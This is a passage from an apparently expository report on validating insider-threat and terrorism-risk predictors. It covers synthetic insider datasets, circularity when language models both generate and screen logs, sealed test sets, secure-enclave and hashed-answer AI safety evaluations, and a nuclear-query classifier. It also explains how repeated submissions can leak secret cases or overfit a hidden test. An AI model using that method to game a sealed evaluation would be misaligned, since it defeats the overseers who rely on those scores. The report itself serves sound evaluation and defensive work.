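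Public sources create the same distortion as uneven patrols. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers lacked the information to score half of the TRAP-18's items in the average case. Journalists and courts investigate attackers more thoroughly than people who never attack. Suppose attackers and non-attackers both show 10 of the 18 signs, but public sources report 8 of the attackers' signs and only 5 of the non-attackers'. The tool would appear to distinguish the two groups even though they show the same number of signs. Raters who know that a person attacked may also interpret ambiguous evidence as a warning sign.

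### What the reviews conclude

By the end of 2025, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues had also reviewed seven papers that appeared too late for their main analysis, including the Australian VERA-2R study. None of these studies followed people to see who became violent either. Another systematic review, Clesle (2024), also found that data on predictive validity were rarely available.

*Seeing through troubled water* (2025) is more favourable. It reviews the TRAP-18 and the LATERAN-IT, another tool that looks for warning behaviours, and concludes that they seem able to identify people who are planning terrorist violence, although more research is needed. This is compatible with the other reviews if the claim covers only people who have already begun to prepare an attack. They may well behave differently from other extremists, and police with a tip-off need to recognise that behaviour. A parole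 board has the harder task of predicting who will begin preparing in the next five years.

*Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, a Justice Trends article by the TRAP-18's developer, calls the tool the most scientifically validated of its kind and says it estimates risk accurately. The first claim is plausible, since 13 of the 20 studies in Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues' review concern the TRAP-18. Comparisons of people whose outcomes the researchers already knew don't establish the second claim, because accurate risk estimates have to match how often people with a given score go on to attack.

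None of the 20 studies tested the overall judgements of low, moderate or high risk that practitioners make in real cases. The reviewers still recommend keeping the tools as checklists, because research on ordinary crime shows that structured assessments outperform unaided judgement. This is a fairly good argument from a group whose outcomes can be observed, since many prisoners reoffend and leave a record. It supports using some structure, but it can't show that these particular tools have the right items.

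Some of the data for a better test may already exist. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suggest linking past ERG22+ assessments to the later criminal records of the people assessed. If 3% of them reoffended, a sample of 1,000 would include about 30 reoffenders, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 57% to within about 18 percentage points. The analysis would have to account for supervision, because a tool will look less accurate if probation officers watch people rated as high risk closely enough to stop them from reoffending.

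## Planted cases, simulation and circular validation

When the records hold too few real offenders, a validator can create artificial ones. An injection test plants known bad cases in ordinary data, while a simulation generates the ordinary data too. Both methods let the validator know which of the created cases are guilty, whereas real records seldom give such complete information. But someone has to decide how the guilty behave, and a predictor can pass simply because its builders made the same assumptions.

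### Injection tests

Greitzer and Ferryman did not know what any of their 167 email senders had done, so they added writing by six people whose deeds are well known. These were the spies Aldrich Ames and Anna Chapman, the American Revolutionary War traitor Benedict Arnold, Adolf Hitler, and the terrorists Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik. A program counted how often each writer used words associated with the personality traits of neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Greitzer and Ferryman then expressed each result as a number of standard deviations from the average, on the theory that outliers may pose a higher risk.

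The six planted authors had the six highest scores for neuroticism. All six were among the seven lowest for conscientiousness, and five of them had the five lowest scores for agreeableness. Greitzer and Ferryman identified outliers with a rule that holds for any distribution with a single peak: at most 4/(9*z*²) of the values lie more than *z* standard deviations from the mean. Setting this share to 5% gives a threshold of 2.98 standard deviations. Ames, Arnold, Kaczynski and Hitler were beyond the threshold on all three traits, and Breivik was beyond it on two. Chapman is not on the list of outliers.

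Luck cannot explain this result, because six texts placed at random in a ranking of 173 would take the top six places about once in 34 billion attempts. But Greitzer and Ferryman, who offer the study as a demonstration of the method, acknowledge that the planted texts also differed from office email in format, culture and era. Arnold wrote in the eighteenth century, so a program that only detected differences from modern office email would also have ranked him highly.

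The study did not plant texts of the same kind by harmless authors, a control that could have separated these explanations. It could have paired Arnold's writing with letters by a general who stayed loyal, and Kaczynski's with essays by a peaceful critic of technology. If the harmless authors also ranked at the top, the program would be detecting format. Six harmless texts might be enough, because if the scores reflected only format, the chance that all six notorious authors would outrank all six harmless ones is one in 924.

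The harmless texts would also have to match the Ames and Chapman texts in length. Greitzer and Ferryman had only 817 words from Ames and 82 from Chapman, while the average sender contributed about 31,000. Suppose 2% of a typical writer's words fall into some category, with a standard deviation between writers of 0.3 percentage points. One extra word in that category would raise the percentage in an 82-word text by 1.2 points, or four standard deviations, which could make the text an outlier.

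Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, avoided the format mismatch by planting fictional crimes in records of real people's computer activity. They scripted stories about malicious insiders and turned each story into a timed sequence of computer actions. They then picked the real users whose jobs and activities best matched the characters, and blended the fictional actions into those users' records. They counted the same story with different users, or in a different period, as a new test case.

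This produces many test cases from a few stories, which can make the results look more precise than they are. Suppose ten stories with 20 casts each give 200 test cases, and a detector finds every version of six stories and no version of the other four, for a detection rate of 60%. Treating the 200 cases as independent gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But the detector's success depended only on the story, so the real sample size is ten, and the true rate for stories of this kind could be from 26% to 88%. Estimating a rate near 80% to within ten points would take about 60 independent stories.

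As with personnel files, a real offender hidden among the background users would count as a false alarm if the predictor found one.

### Synthetic companies

Employers rarely release even the background data, because it shows what their staff read and write. Some researchers therefore simulate the whole workforce. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) discusses the benefits and limits of synthetic insider data and what "realism" means for it. This work is associated with the CERT dataset, named after a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Many later researchers have used the dataset to train and test detectors.

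According to *Chimera*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Xie and colleagues, CERT's artificial employees follow repetitive rules and exchange messages with little meaning. Yu and colleagues replaced the rules with language models. In their simulation, each of 20 employees is a group of AI agents with a job, a personality type and access to a browser, files and email. The agents hold meetings, plan their days and remember what they did the day before. Some also carry out attacks while continuing their normal work. The 15 types of attack come from public records of real cases. *Chimera* simulates a month at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution.

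Five security experts rated 100 log entries from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 (very unrealistic) to 5 (very realistic). Chimera scored 4.20, CERT scored 1.78, and TWOS, which Yu and colleagues treat as the real-world standard, scored 4.25. The experts agreed closely. However, TWOS comes from a five-day competition among university students, so Chimera's logs were rated about as realistic as logs from students acting as insiders.

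Simulated data can also look realistic to experts but misrepresent how real offenders behave. An expert can tell whether an email sounds like something a colleague would write, but detection depends on patterns across many insiders over time, such as what share of them copy files at night and how long they wait after a grievance. Even if every entry in a log is believable, all the simulated thieves may steal within a week of being passed over for promotion, when real ones wait for months. Experts who rate entries separately can't see this, and few have seen enough real insiders to know the correct figures.

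Statistical measures of realism have similar limits. Yu and colleagues calculated a compression score of 77.9% for Chimera, 41.2% for CERT and 21.6% for TWOS, and interpreted a high score as a sign of varied behaviour. But they define the score as the share of a log that compression removes, and repetitive text compresses best. Unless the formula is a misprint, Chimera's logs were the most repetitive. If their interpretation is right instead, TWOS, the only dataset made by humans, was the least varied, so variety is a poor guide to realism.

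The artificial company's behavior also depends on which language model runs it. Given identical instructions, employees ended their working day at 19:01 on average under Google's Gemini, 19:48 under OpenAI's GPT-4o and 22:47 under DeepSeek. The GPT-4o employees also communicated about eight times as much as the Gemini ones. Yu and colleagues think the DeepSeek employees worked late because they got stuck in loops refining documents. A detector that treats late work as suspicious would probably raise more false alarms in the DeepSeek company, for reasons unrelated to how human employees behave.

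### How a test becomes circular

Circular validation is a test that a predictor passes because the test data rest on the predictor's own assumptions. Suppose the author of a simulator makes every insider copy files at night, and a detector that looks for this catches 95% of the simulated insiders. Only 30% of real insiders copy files at night. The detector catches 95% of those and 5% of the others, so

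true detection rate = 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 5% = 32%

The test cannot reveal the error. Adding another 10,000 simulated insiders would only narrow the margin of error around 95%, because they would also copy files at night. Setting aside half of the simulated cases for a final check would not help either, because they come from the same simulator. The validator has to find out from another source what share of real insiders copy files at night.

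The simulator and the detector may have different authors who believe the same thing about insiders. In other cases, one program contains both the prediction and the test. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small benchmark for military planning in which software generates the plans, the opponent's replies and the scores. One side's average advantage fell from 0.516 when the opponent considered one reply to 0.479 when it considered 16. A fall was almost certain, because the advantage depends on the difference between the two sides' quality scores and the opponent always chose its highest-scoring reply. Having more replies to choose from could only help the opponent on average. Vidra and colleagues state that the benchmark is synthetic and not an operational planning system.

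A model and its test can also share assumptions when the same experts supply both. The Bayesian network for personnel risk, for example, matched the two experts who had supplied its numbers much more closely than a retrained version matched ten other raters.

Shared training data can have the same effect when language models both create and screen the test cases. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) generated 385 log entries, four of them malicious, and had two language models look for the threats. According to the abstract, one of those two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, synthesised the logs, but the method section describes a program that language models first drafted and people then inspected and debugged.

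| Model | Threats found | False alarms among harmless entries (average of three runs) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 4 | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 44.5% | 2.3% |

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because there were only four threats. Each model's true miss rate on such threats could be as high as 53%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Three runs on the same four entries don't amount to 12 threats. The entries were also artificially easy to interpret in one respect, because each had a field recording whether the application was approved. Gelman and colleagues print two examples, a harmless entry from an approved application and a malicious one from an unapproved application. If most entries followed this pattern, a model could have done well just by reading that field.

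Sonnet's lower false-alarm rate has at least two explanations. It may be better at screening logs, or it may be less likely to flag logs that resemble what it would generate. The experiment used only one generator, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gelman and colleagues also had to change their instructions and repeat the analysis because they had added a column with the true labels to the data before the models screened it.

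If only one log entry in 100,000 were malicious, and a detector caught every malicious entry but had Sonnet's false-alarm rate, only about one in 10,000 of its alarms would be correct.

### Records shaped by earlier predictions

Validation on real data can also be circular if the predictor's past flags determined what entered the records. The best-known case is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol those places.

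Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but old records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because the police used to spend more time in A. A predictor trained on these records forecasts that 60% of crime will occur in A, so the police send 60% of their patrols there. Each patrol records about the same number of crimes, so the new records again show 60% in A. The forecast appears right, and next year's forecast will be the same. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, all the new patrol records will come from A, and the forecasts will become more lopsided every year.

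The police can break the loop by sending some patrols to places chosen at random and testing the predictor only on what those patrols find. Victim surveys would also help because they don't depend on where officers go.

Random checks are much less useful when the act is rare. The employer in the earlier example has 50 thieves among 100,000 staff. Suppose its risk score flags only 15 of the thieves, and the employer investigates only flagged staff and finds all 15. Every known thief had a flag, so the score seems to have 100% sensitivity when the true figure is 30%. Investigating 1,000 unflagged people at random would uncover 0.4 of the 35 missed thieves on average, so the employer would probably find none and conclude that the score works.

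### Language models as simulated people

Language models can also replace human role-players. A validator can describe a person and a situation to a model, ask what that person would do, and repeat this thousands of times cheaply. The models can often reproduce people's survey answers and behavior in experiments, but their mistakes are hard to predict.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on using language models to simulate people. In one replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. This is impressive, but the method would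 be hard to apply to terrorists because few will agree to an in-depth interview.

In the same replication that produced the 81% figure, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose one model had both rates, and half of the effects a validator wanted to test were real. Of every 200 effects, the model would give positive results for 81 of the 100 real ones and 83 of the 100 others. Only 49% of its positive results would be real effects, so a positive result would be no more informative than the 50% the validator started with. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models, but a validator needs to know the second rate before trusting the first.

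*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models simulated the participants in 12 published studies of human behaviour, covering 45 hypotheses that later research supported. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. The models probably encountered these well-known experiments in training, so they may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

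In one of the failures, the simulated participants often chose a safe option over a gamble whether the choice was described in terms of gains or losses. People tend to prefer the safe option when the choice is described in terms of gains, but the gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. A simulation of attackers might therefore underestimate how readily someone who expects to lose will take a risk.

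More detailed descriptions did not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues added a life story to each simulated participant's age, gender and occupation, agreement with the human results barely changed on average, improving noticeably for 15 hypotheses and getting worse for 11. A detailed profile of a terrorist might therefore make a simulation more convincing without making it more accurate.

Simulated people have also failed as stand-ins for ordinary customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which an AI agent handles a user's retail requests, such as returning an order. The same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the user.

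People in four countries then played the user in 18 of the tasks. For participants in the United States, the agent's success rate at each difficulty level differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On one group of easier tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulation that is adequate for one group may be poor for another.

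Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. They sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and would then look impossible. Another five simulated runs would also have given a success rate above zero across such tasks, so the fair comparison is between people and a fresh set of simulated runs.

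None of these retail tasks or classic experiments involved someone with harmful intentions, and two patterns in Hullman and colleagues' review suggest that adversaries may be especially difficult to simulate. First, when models speak as a member of a social group, their answers tend to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what its members say. A simulated extremist may therefore be a caricature, and a predictor built by outsiders could match it well. Second, models often follow economic theories of rational choice more closely than people do. A game-theoretic model that assumes a rational attacker would then predict simulated attackers better than human ones, which is also circular validation.

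### Checks against circularity

The simplest check is to have a team that has never seen the detector write the scripts or the simulator, using its own sources. The two teams may still make the same assumptions if they read the same few case reports.

Training a detector on one artificial company and testing it on another shows how much of what it learned is specific to the first simulator. Yu and colleagues did this with four detectors, training them on CERT data and testing them on Chimera. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT, but only between 0.46 and 0.47 on Chimera.

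Even these scores overstate how well the detectors worked. Three of the four had a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of 30% and an accuracy of 30%, which means that they flagged every case in a dataset where 30% of cases were malicious. Flagging everyone gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46, so those three detectors showed no ability to tell malicious cases from benign ones in the new company. There is little reason to trust a detector in a real company if it fails in another artificial one.

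Yu and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on Chimera generalise better, but this holds for only one of the four detectors. It kept scores of about 0.74 to 0.80 on the other datasets, while the other three scored between 0.32 and 0.64 when tested on CERT.

When language models both generate and screen the cases, the validator can cross them. The following detection rates are invented.

| | Logs generated by model A | Logs generated by model B |
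|---|---|---|
| Screened by model A | 95% | 78% |
| Screened by model B | 80% | 94% |

Each model does best on its own logs, by about 15 percentage points on average, because the generator and detector match. The lower figures are a better guide to performance on logs from elsewhere. But testing each model on the other's logs cannot reveal a flawed assumption built into both. If A and B both simulate every insider as copying files at night, all four numbers will be too high.

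Human data that was not used to build the simulation can correct such errors. Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using it. Many researchers take the first, showing that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and then relying on simulated answers in another. This approach has no statistical guarantee, and the scenarios may have been in the model's training data. In a collection of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one compared predictions on novel scenarios.

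The alternative, statistical calibration, uses human answers to estimate the simulation's error and subtract it. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated attackers choose target A. The validator also has 200 human role-players, each with a simulated counterpart. Of the humans, 45% choose A, but 58% of their counterparts do. The simulation overstates the share by 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 13 points, or 47%.

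The gain in precision is modest. If the simulated counterparts make the same choice as the humans 80% of the time, the margin of error is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 humans alone. The 10,000 simulated attackers improve precision about as much as 60 extra human players would. The correction also applies only to people like the 200 role-players, so calibrating the simulation to real attackers would require data on them.

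To measure the simulation's accuracy across a range of scenarios, a validator can first list them all. The list might contain 1,000 versions of a game with different rewards and numbers of guards. The validator has people play 100 of them, chosen at random, then uses 50 of those to improve the model's instructions and the other 50 to measure its accuracy. As Hullman and colleagues explain, random selection makes this estimate valid for the whole list even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the list.

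Without suitable human data, the validator can still vary the assumptions. In the earlier example, the true detection rate depends on the share of insiders who copy files at night.

| Share of insiders who copy files at night | True detection rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 10% | 14% |

If the employer needs to catch at least half of all insiders, the detector is good enough only if at least half of insiders copy files at night. A few case files can help to check whether they do. Suppose three of ten past insiders copied files at night. The true share could be from about 7% to 65%, which gives a detection rate between 11% and 64%. Ten cases are enough to rule out the simulated result of 95%, if they are representative. They probably aren't, because insiders who work at night may be easier to catch and so overrepresented in the case files. In that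 case, the true detection rate is lower than the files suggest.

### Legitimate uses of simulation

Simulation is most reliable for questions about the model or the study design, because the answers don't depend on how real adversaries behave. For example, Vidra and colleagues used it to debug their benchmark. They discovered that a setting meant to change how the benchmark framed a scenario had no effect on the plans, because changing it altered the results by exactly zero. After they fixed the fault, the same change altered the results by 0.066. They report this as a lesson about benchmark design, not as an estimate of how framing affects real planners.

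Another use is parameter recovery. The validator picks a value for a model quantity, simulates data with it, and checks whether the fitting procedure returns the same value. The earlier SUQR example has three equally attractive areas, unequal patrols and a true deterrent weight *w* of −4. If the formula is right, the estimates of *w* should fall within roughly these ranges 95% of the time.

| Recorded attacks | Range of estimates of *w* |
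|---|---|
| 20 | −8.2 to 0.2 |
| 50 | −6.7 to −1.3 |
| 500 | −4.8 to −3.2 |

With 20 attacks, the validator could not even be confident that patrols deter poachers, although in the simulation they do. The same calculation helps to plan a study by showing that estimating *w* to within one unit would take about 360 attacks. A more serious problem arises if the validator doesn't know how attractive each area is. No number of attacks under a single patrol plan can then determine *w*, because poachers may avoid the most heavily patrolled area because of the patrols or because it has few animals, and both explanations fit the records equally well. The calculation shows, before any data are collected, that the validator would have to vary the patrols.

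Simulation can also establish an upper limit on a model's accuracy. In *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats* (2013), Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues built a network that linked personality, stress and job satisfaction to misbehaviour at work. They then surveyed 486 people online and revised the network to fit the answers. They tested how well both versions predicted which of five levels of misbehaviour a person belonged to, using cases generated by the network itself and the survey respondents.

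| Error rate | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour towards colleagues, simulated cases | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| Misbehaviour towards colleagues, survey respondents | 66.5% | 64.8% |
| Misbehaviour towards the organisation, simulated cases | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Misbehaviour towards the organisation, survey respondents | 66.9% | 61.9% |

When a network is tested on cases simulated from itself, its assumptions about how the variables are related are exactly right, so its only errors come from chance. The original network still got 48% of these cases wrong when predicting misbehaviour towards the organisation. Accuracy was lower on survey cases, by about 19 percentage points for the original network and 7 for the revised one, because people differ from the networks' assumptions.

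The original network did better than the other version on simulated cases but worse on real people. It assumed stronger relationships between the variables, which made its artificial employees easier to predict. Anyone who had compared the two versions only on their own simulated data would have wrongly chosen the original.

The survey result is less impressive than it looks. Axelrad and colleagues took the revised network's numbers from the full survey and then tested it on the same respondents, which gave it some advantage over the original. They also compare the error rates with 80%, the rate for random guessing among five levels. For misbehaviour towards the organisation, always guessing the most common level would have been wrong at most 76% of the time, because only 14 of the 486 respondents were in the lowest level. Respondents also estimated what share of their colleagues would misbehave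 instead of reporting their own behaviour, on the theory that people assume others are like themselves.

The limit is also conditional, because the network could do better than its simulated score if the real relationships were stronger than those built into it. Knowing the limit can still save the cost of a study. If an employer needed an error rate below 40%, the original network's 48% error rate on its own simulated cases would have been a good reason to look for better predictors before surveying anyone.

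## Testing against outcomes that someone else keeps secret

Sometimes the real outcomes exist, but their owner cannot release them. For example, a security agency has files on the spies it has caught, and a weapons laboratory knows which technical questions are dangerous. The owner can still use this information as a sealed test set, which the predictor's builders never see, and give them only a score. If the data record what people actually did, the score is evidence of criterion validity, which most substitutes for real outcomes can't provide.

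### The procedure

The builder first freezes the predictor, including the threshold for raising a flag, and gives the holder a hash of the frozen files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Anyone who later has the files can recompute the hash to check that the predictor in use is the one that was tested.

Next, the builder and the holder agree in writing on the statistics and the failure rule. Vermillion, Brown and Buede (2019) warn in *Applying Model-Based Validation to Inference Enterprise System Architecture Selection* that generic measures such as the F1 score can harm an organisation's mission. Suppose a workforce includes ten spies. Predictor A finds nine of them and raises 17 false alarms, while predictor B finds five and raises five false alarms. Both have an F1 score of 0.5. But if missing a spy does as much harm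 as 100 false alarms, A's errors do as much harm as 117 false alarms and B's do as much as 505.

The holder then runs the predictor and releases only the total numbers of real and harmless cases and how many of each the predictor flagged. Without the harmless cases, a predictor that flagged everybody would get a perfect score.

### What moves, and what stays hidden

The builder and the holder must also decide where the test takes place.

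| Arrangement | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor goes to the data holder | The data | The holder can copy the predictor or install it wrongly |
| Sanitised data go to the builder | The predictor, and people's identities if the sanitising works | Sanitising can change the result |
| Both go into a protected environment | The data and the predictor | Both sides have to trust whoever supplies and verifies the equipment |
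| The holder publishes questions with hashed answers | The predictor, and answers that are hard to guess | Outsiders can guess answers that have few possible values |
| The holder releases only summary statistics | Individual records | Builders can forecast how a detector will perform, but can't run it |

Sanitising data means removing or replacing names and other sensitive details. Killourhy and Maxion, of Carnegie Mellon University, repeated an earlier evaluation of an insider-threat detector on raw data and on three sanitised versions of it. Two of the three sanitising methods, both common in practice, changed the results.

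For example, suppose a detector counts the files that each employee opens for the first time. Most employees open the same ten files every day, and a thief suddenly opens ten new ones. The thief still stands out if the holder replaces each file name with a permanent code, but if the holder assigns new codes every day, everyone seems to open ten new files daily and the detector can't tell the thief from anyone else. The holder can check for such effects by running a simple detector on both the raw and the sanitised data before releasing anything.

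### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that encrypts whatever it is processing, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Before sending any secrets, each side can check that this hash matches the hash of the software it agreed to.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used the old public language model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

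*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2026 pilots that used real secrets. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. In the paper's procedure, each side uploads its material and code to the enclave, then reviews the other's code. Either side can hide parts of its code, but those parts may use only listed operations that cannot send data out. The enclave runs the test after both sides approve.

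*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model. In general, this guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. The arrangement probably protects prompts better than a contract alone, but the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing. An agency testing a vendor's risk score on its own spy files could avoid this by using a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

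### Publishing hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test AI models for dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers. Experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor sends each question to the other experts, who independently answer it and hash their answers. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered with matching hashes, then publishes those questions with the hashes. A developer can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash. The hashes match only if the wording is identical, so each question needs a single unambiguous answer.

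Answers must also be hard to guess, because outsiders can hash guesses until one matches. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hashing method that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, trying 10,000 candidate answers would take about a week, but trying both answers to a yes-or-no question would take two minutes.

Hashing is therefore poorly suited to most predictions about adversaries, because these predictions have few possible outcomes. If the question is which of five targets a group attacked, anyone could find the answer in five minutes by trying all five. Hashing 20 yes-or-no outcomes together would create about a million combinations, which one core would need two years to try. But then a predictor that got 19 outcomes right would fail to match, just like one that got none right.

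### Forecasting how a detector will perform

IARPA's SCITE programme, which ran from March 2016 to December 2019, tested forecasts about insider-threat detectors without releasing anyone's records. Under the call for proposals, *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) Program* (2015), the government would give each team a redacted description of part of a working detection system, along with figures such as the share of staff who are dissatisfied and the error rates of software that looks for angry emails. The teams would forecast the system's performance, such as the share of threats it would find, and the government would tell them how accurate their forecasts were.

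The teams also had to give a "60% range" for each forecast, and 60% of these ranges were supposed to contain the true value. Checking this takes many forecasts. With 20, a team whose ranges are right 60% of the time will usually have between 8 and 16 that contain the true value. A badly overconfident team, whose ranges are right only 40% of the time, would still have between 8 and 16 more than half the time.

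*Inference Enterprise Modeling for Insider Threat Detection Systems* (Matsumoto, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that three teams competed in the first phase on problems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory created. Buede, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) credit their method of combining several models with winning scores in *Inference enterprise models*. But beating two other teams doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate enough to use.

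The threats in these problems were also not necessarily spies. Matsumoto and colleagues' examples include people who use a work computer outside normal hours and people whose web use changes unusually. An organisation can identify such people from its logs, but nobody has a complete list of its spies. Good forecasts on these problems are evidence that the method works when the behaviour is observable. Applying it to espionage requires the same argument as generalising from poachers to terrorists.

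### What a score gives away

A builder who can submit more than once can learn secrets even if each submission returns only a total. Bricman notes that someone who learns only how many answers are right can change one answer and see whether the total falls. Similarly, suppose a predictor run on personnel files finds 19 of 20 spies, and a second version, identical except that it never flags staff from one small office, finds 18. The builder now knows that one of the spies worked in that office. Returning only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, as does limiting the number of submissions.

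Repeated submissions also overfit a sealed test set, even if nobody intends to cheat. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an AI developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Suppose 27 versions of a predictor each have a true detection rate of 80% and make independent errors. Each has a 7% chance of finding at least 19 of 20 secret cases, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

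The holder should therefore report how many versions the builder submitted and keep some cases back for a final test. IARPA's call allowed the government to run extra tests on some of the teams' tools without telling the teams the specific results, so they could not tune their tools to those tests.

### The classifier for nuclear-weapons queries

In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with the AI model Claude into harmful and harmless discussions of nuclear technology. Because the NNSA could not share classified information, it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was allowed to disclose, and Anthropic built the classifier from this list. Because Anthropic could not share users' conversations, it tested the classifier on artificial prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked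 whether the labels were correct.

| | Artificial prompts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries detected | 94.8% | No rate published. The classifier caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running |
| False alarms | None | No rate published. The classifier flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East |
| Labels that were correct | 96.2% | No rate published |

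All the published rates come from artificial prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier also works well on real traffic, but its examples come from conversations the classifier flagged, so they can't show how many harmful conversations it missed.

All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8% of all the test prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were 300, about 81 were harmless, and none of them was flagged. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, if one in 1,000 real conversations about nuclear technology were harmful, only about 2.5% of flags would be correct. Real conversations are also harder to classify than clear-cut artificial ones,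 as the Middle East example shows.

Anthropic wrote the prompts and could see them, so this was not a sealed test. Anthropic also refined the classifier repeatedly after feedback from the NNSA, but did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing, although Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing. A stronger design would have the NNSA write a final set of prompts that Anthropic never sees and run the frozen classifier on them once.

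### Nineteen out of twenty

Suppose an agency announces that a predictor detected 19 of 20 secret cases, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A predictor whose true rate was at the lower limit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 19 or more, and one at the upper limit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 19 or fewer. If the failure rule requires the lower limit to be above 80%, the predictor fails. To pass with one miss, it would have to find at least 25 of 26 cases.

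The interval accounts only for chance in a random draw of 20 cases, so an outsider has to trust that the agency drew them at random. Suppose the agency has 100 solved cases, 40 with detailed computer records and 60 without, and the predictor detects 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. Its detection rate across all 100 is 68%. If the agency picks its 20 cases from the detailed files because they are easier to use, the predictor will detect 19 of them on average, and the interval around that result excludes the true rate of 68%.

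Outsiders also have to trust that the files label people correctly, that the builder never saw the cases and that the agency has not left out earlier, less successful tests. Governments have similar doubts about tests of AI models. CEPA, a think tank, reports that they do not want to depend on classified US assessments or on AI companies' own claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, and it published an evaluation within a week. But the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so outside testing of this kind depends on the developers' consent.

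An independent auditor with a security clearance could confirm much of what outsiders must otherwise take on trust. Before the test, the agency would give the auditor a numbered list of every case that meets a written rule, and the auditor would pick the 20 test cases at random. The auditor could then compare the labels with the original files, recompute the predictor's hash, check the submission log and recalculate the totals.

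An auditor cannot tell from these files whether the spies the agency caught resemble those it missed. Spies discovered by chance, such as through a defector, may resemble the missed ones more than spies found by the agency's own monitoring do. The agency should report the predictor's score on those chance discoveries separately, even if there are only a few.

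## Measuring how much AI helps a would-be misuser

The earlier chatbot example, with 100 novices in each group, gave an uplift of six percentage points. The margin of error is about nine points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of 15 points. A human uplift study has to be large enough to narrow that range and designed to show whether the AI caused the difference. Its participants show what people with similar skills could do but, unlike role-players, they don't reveal what an adversary would choose.

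### Running a human uplift study

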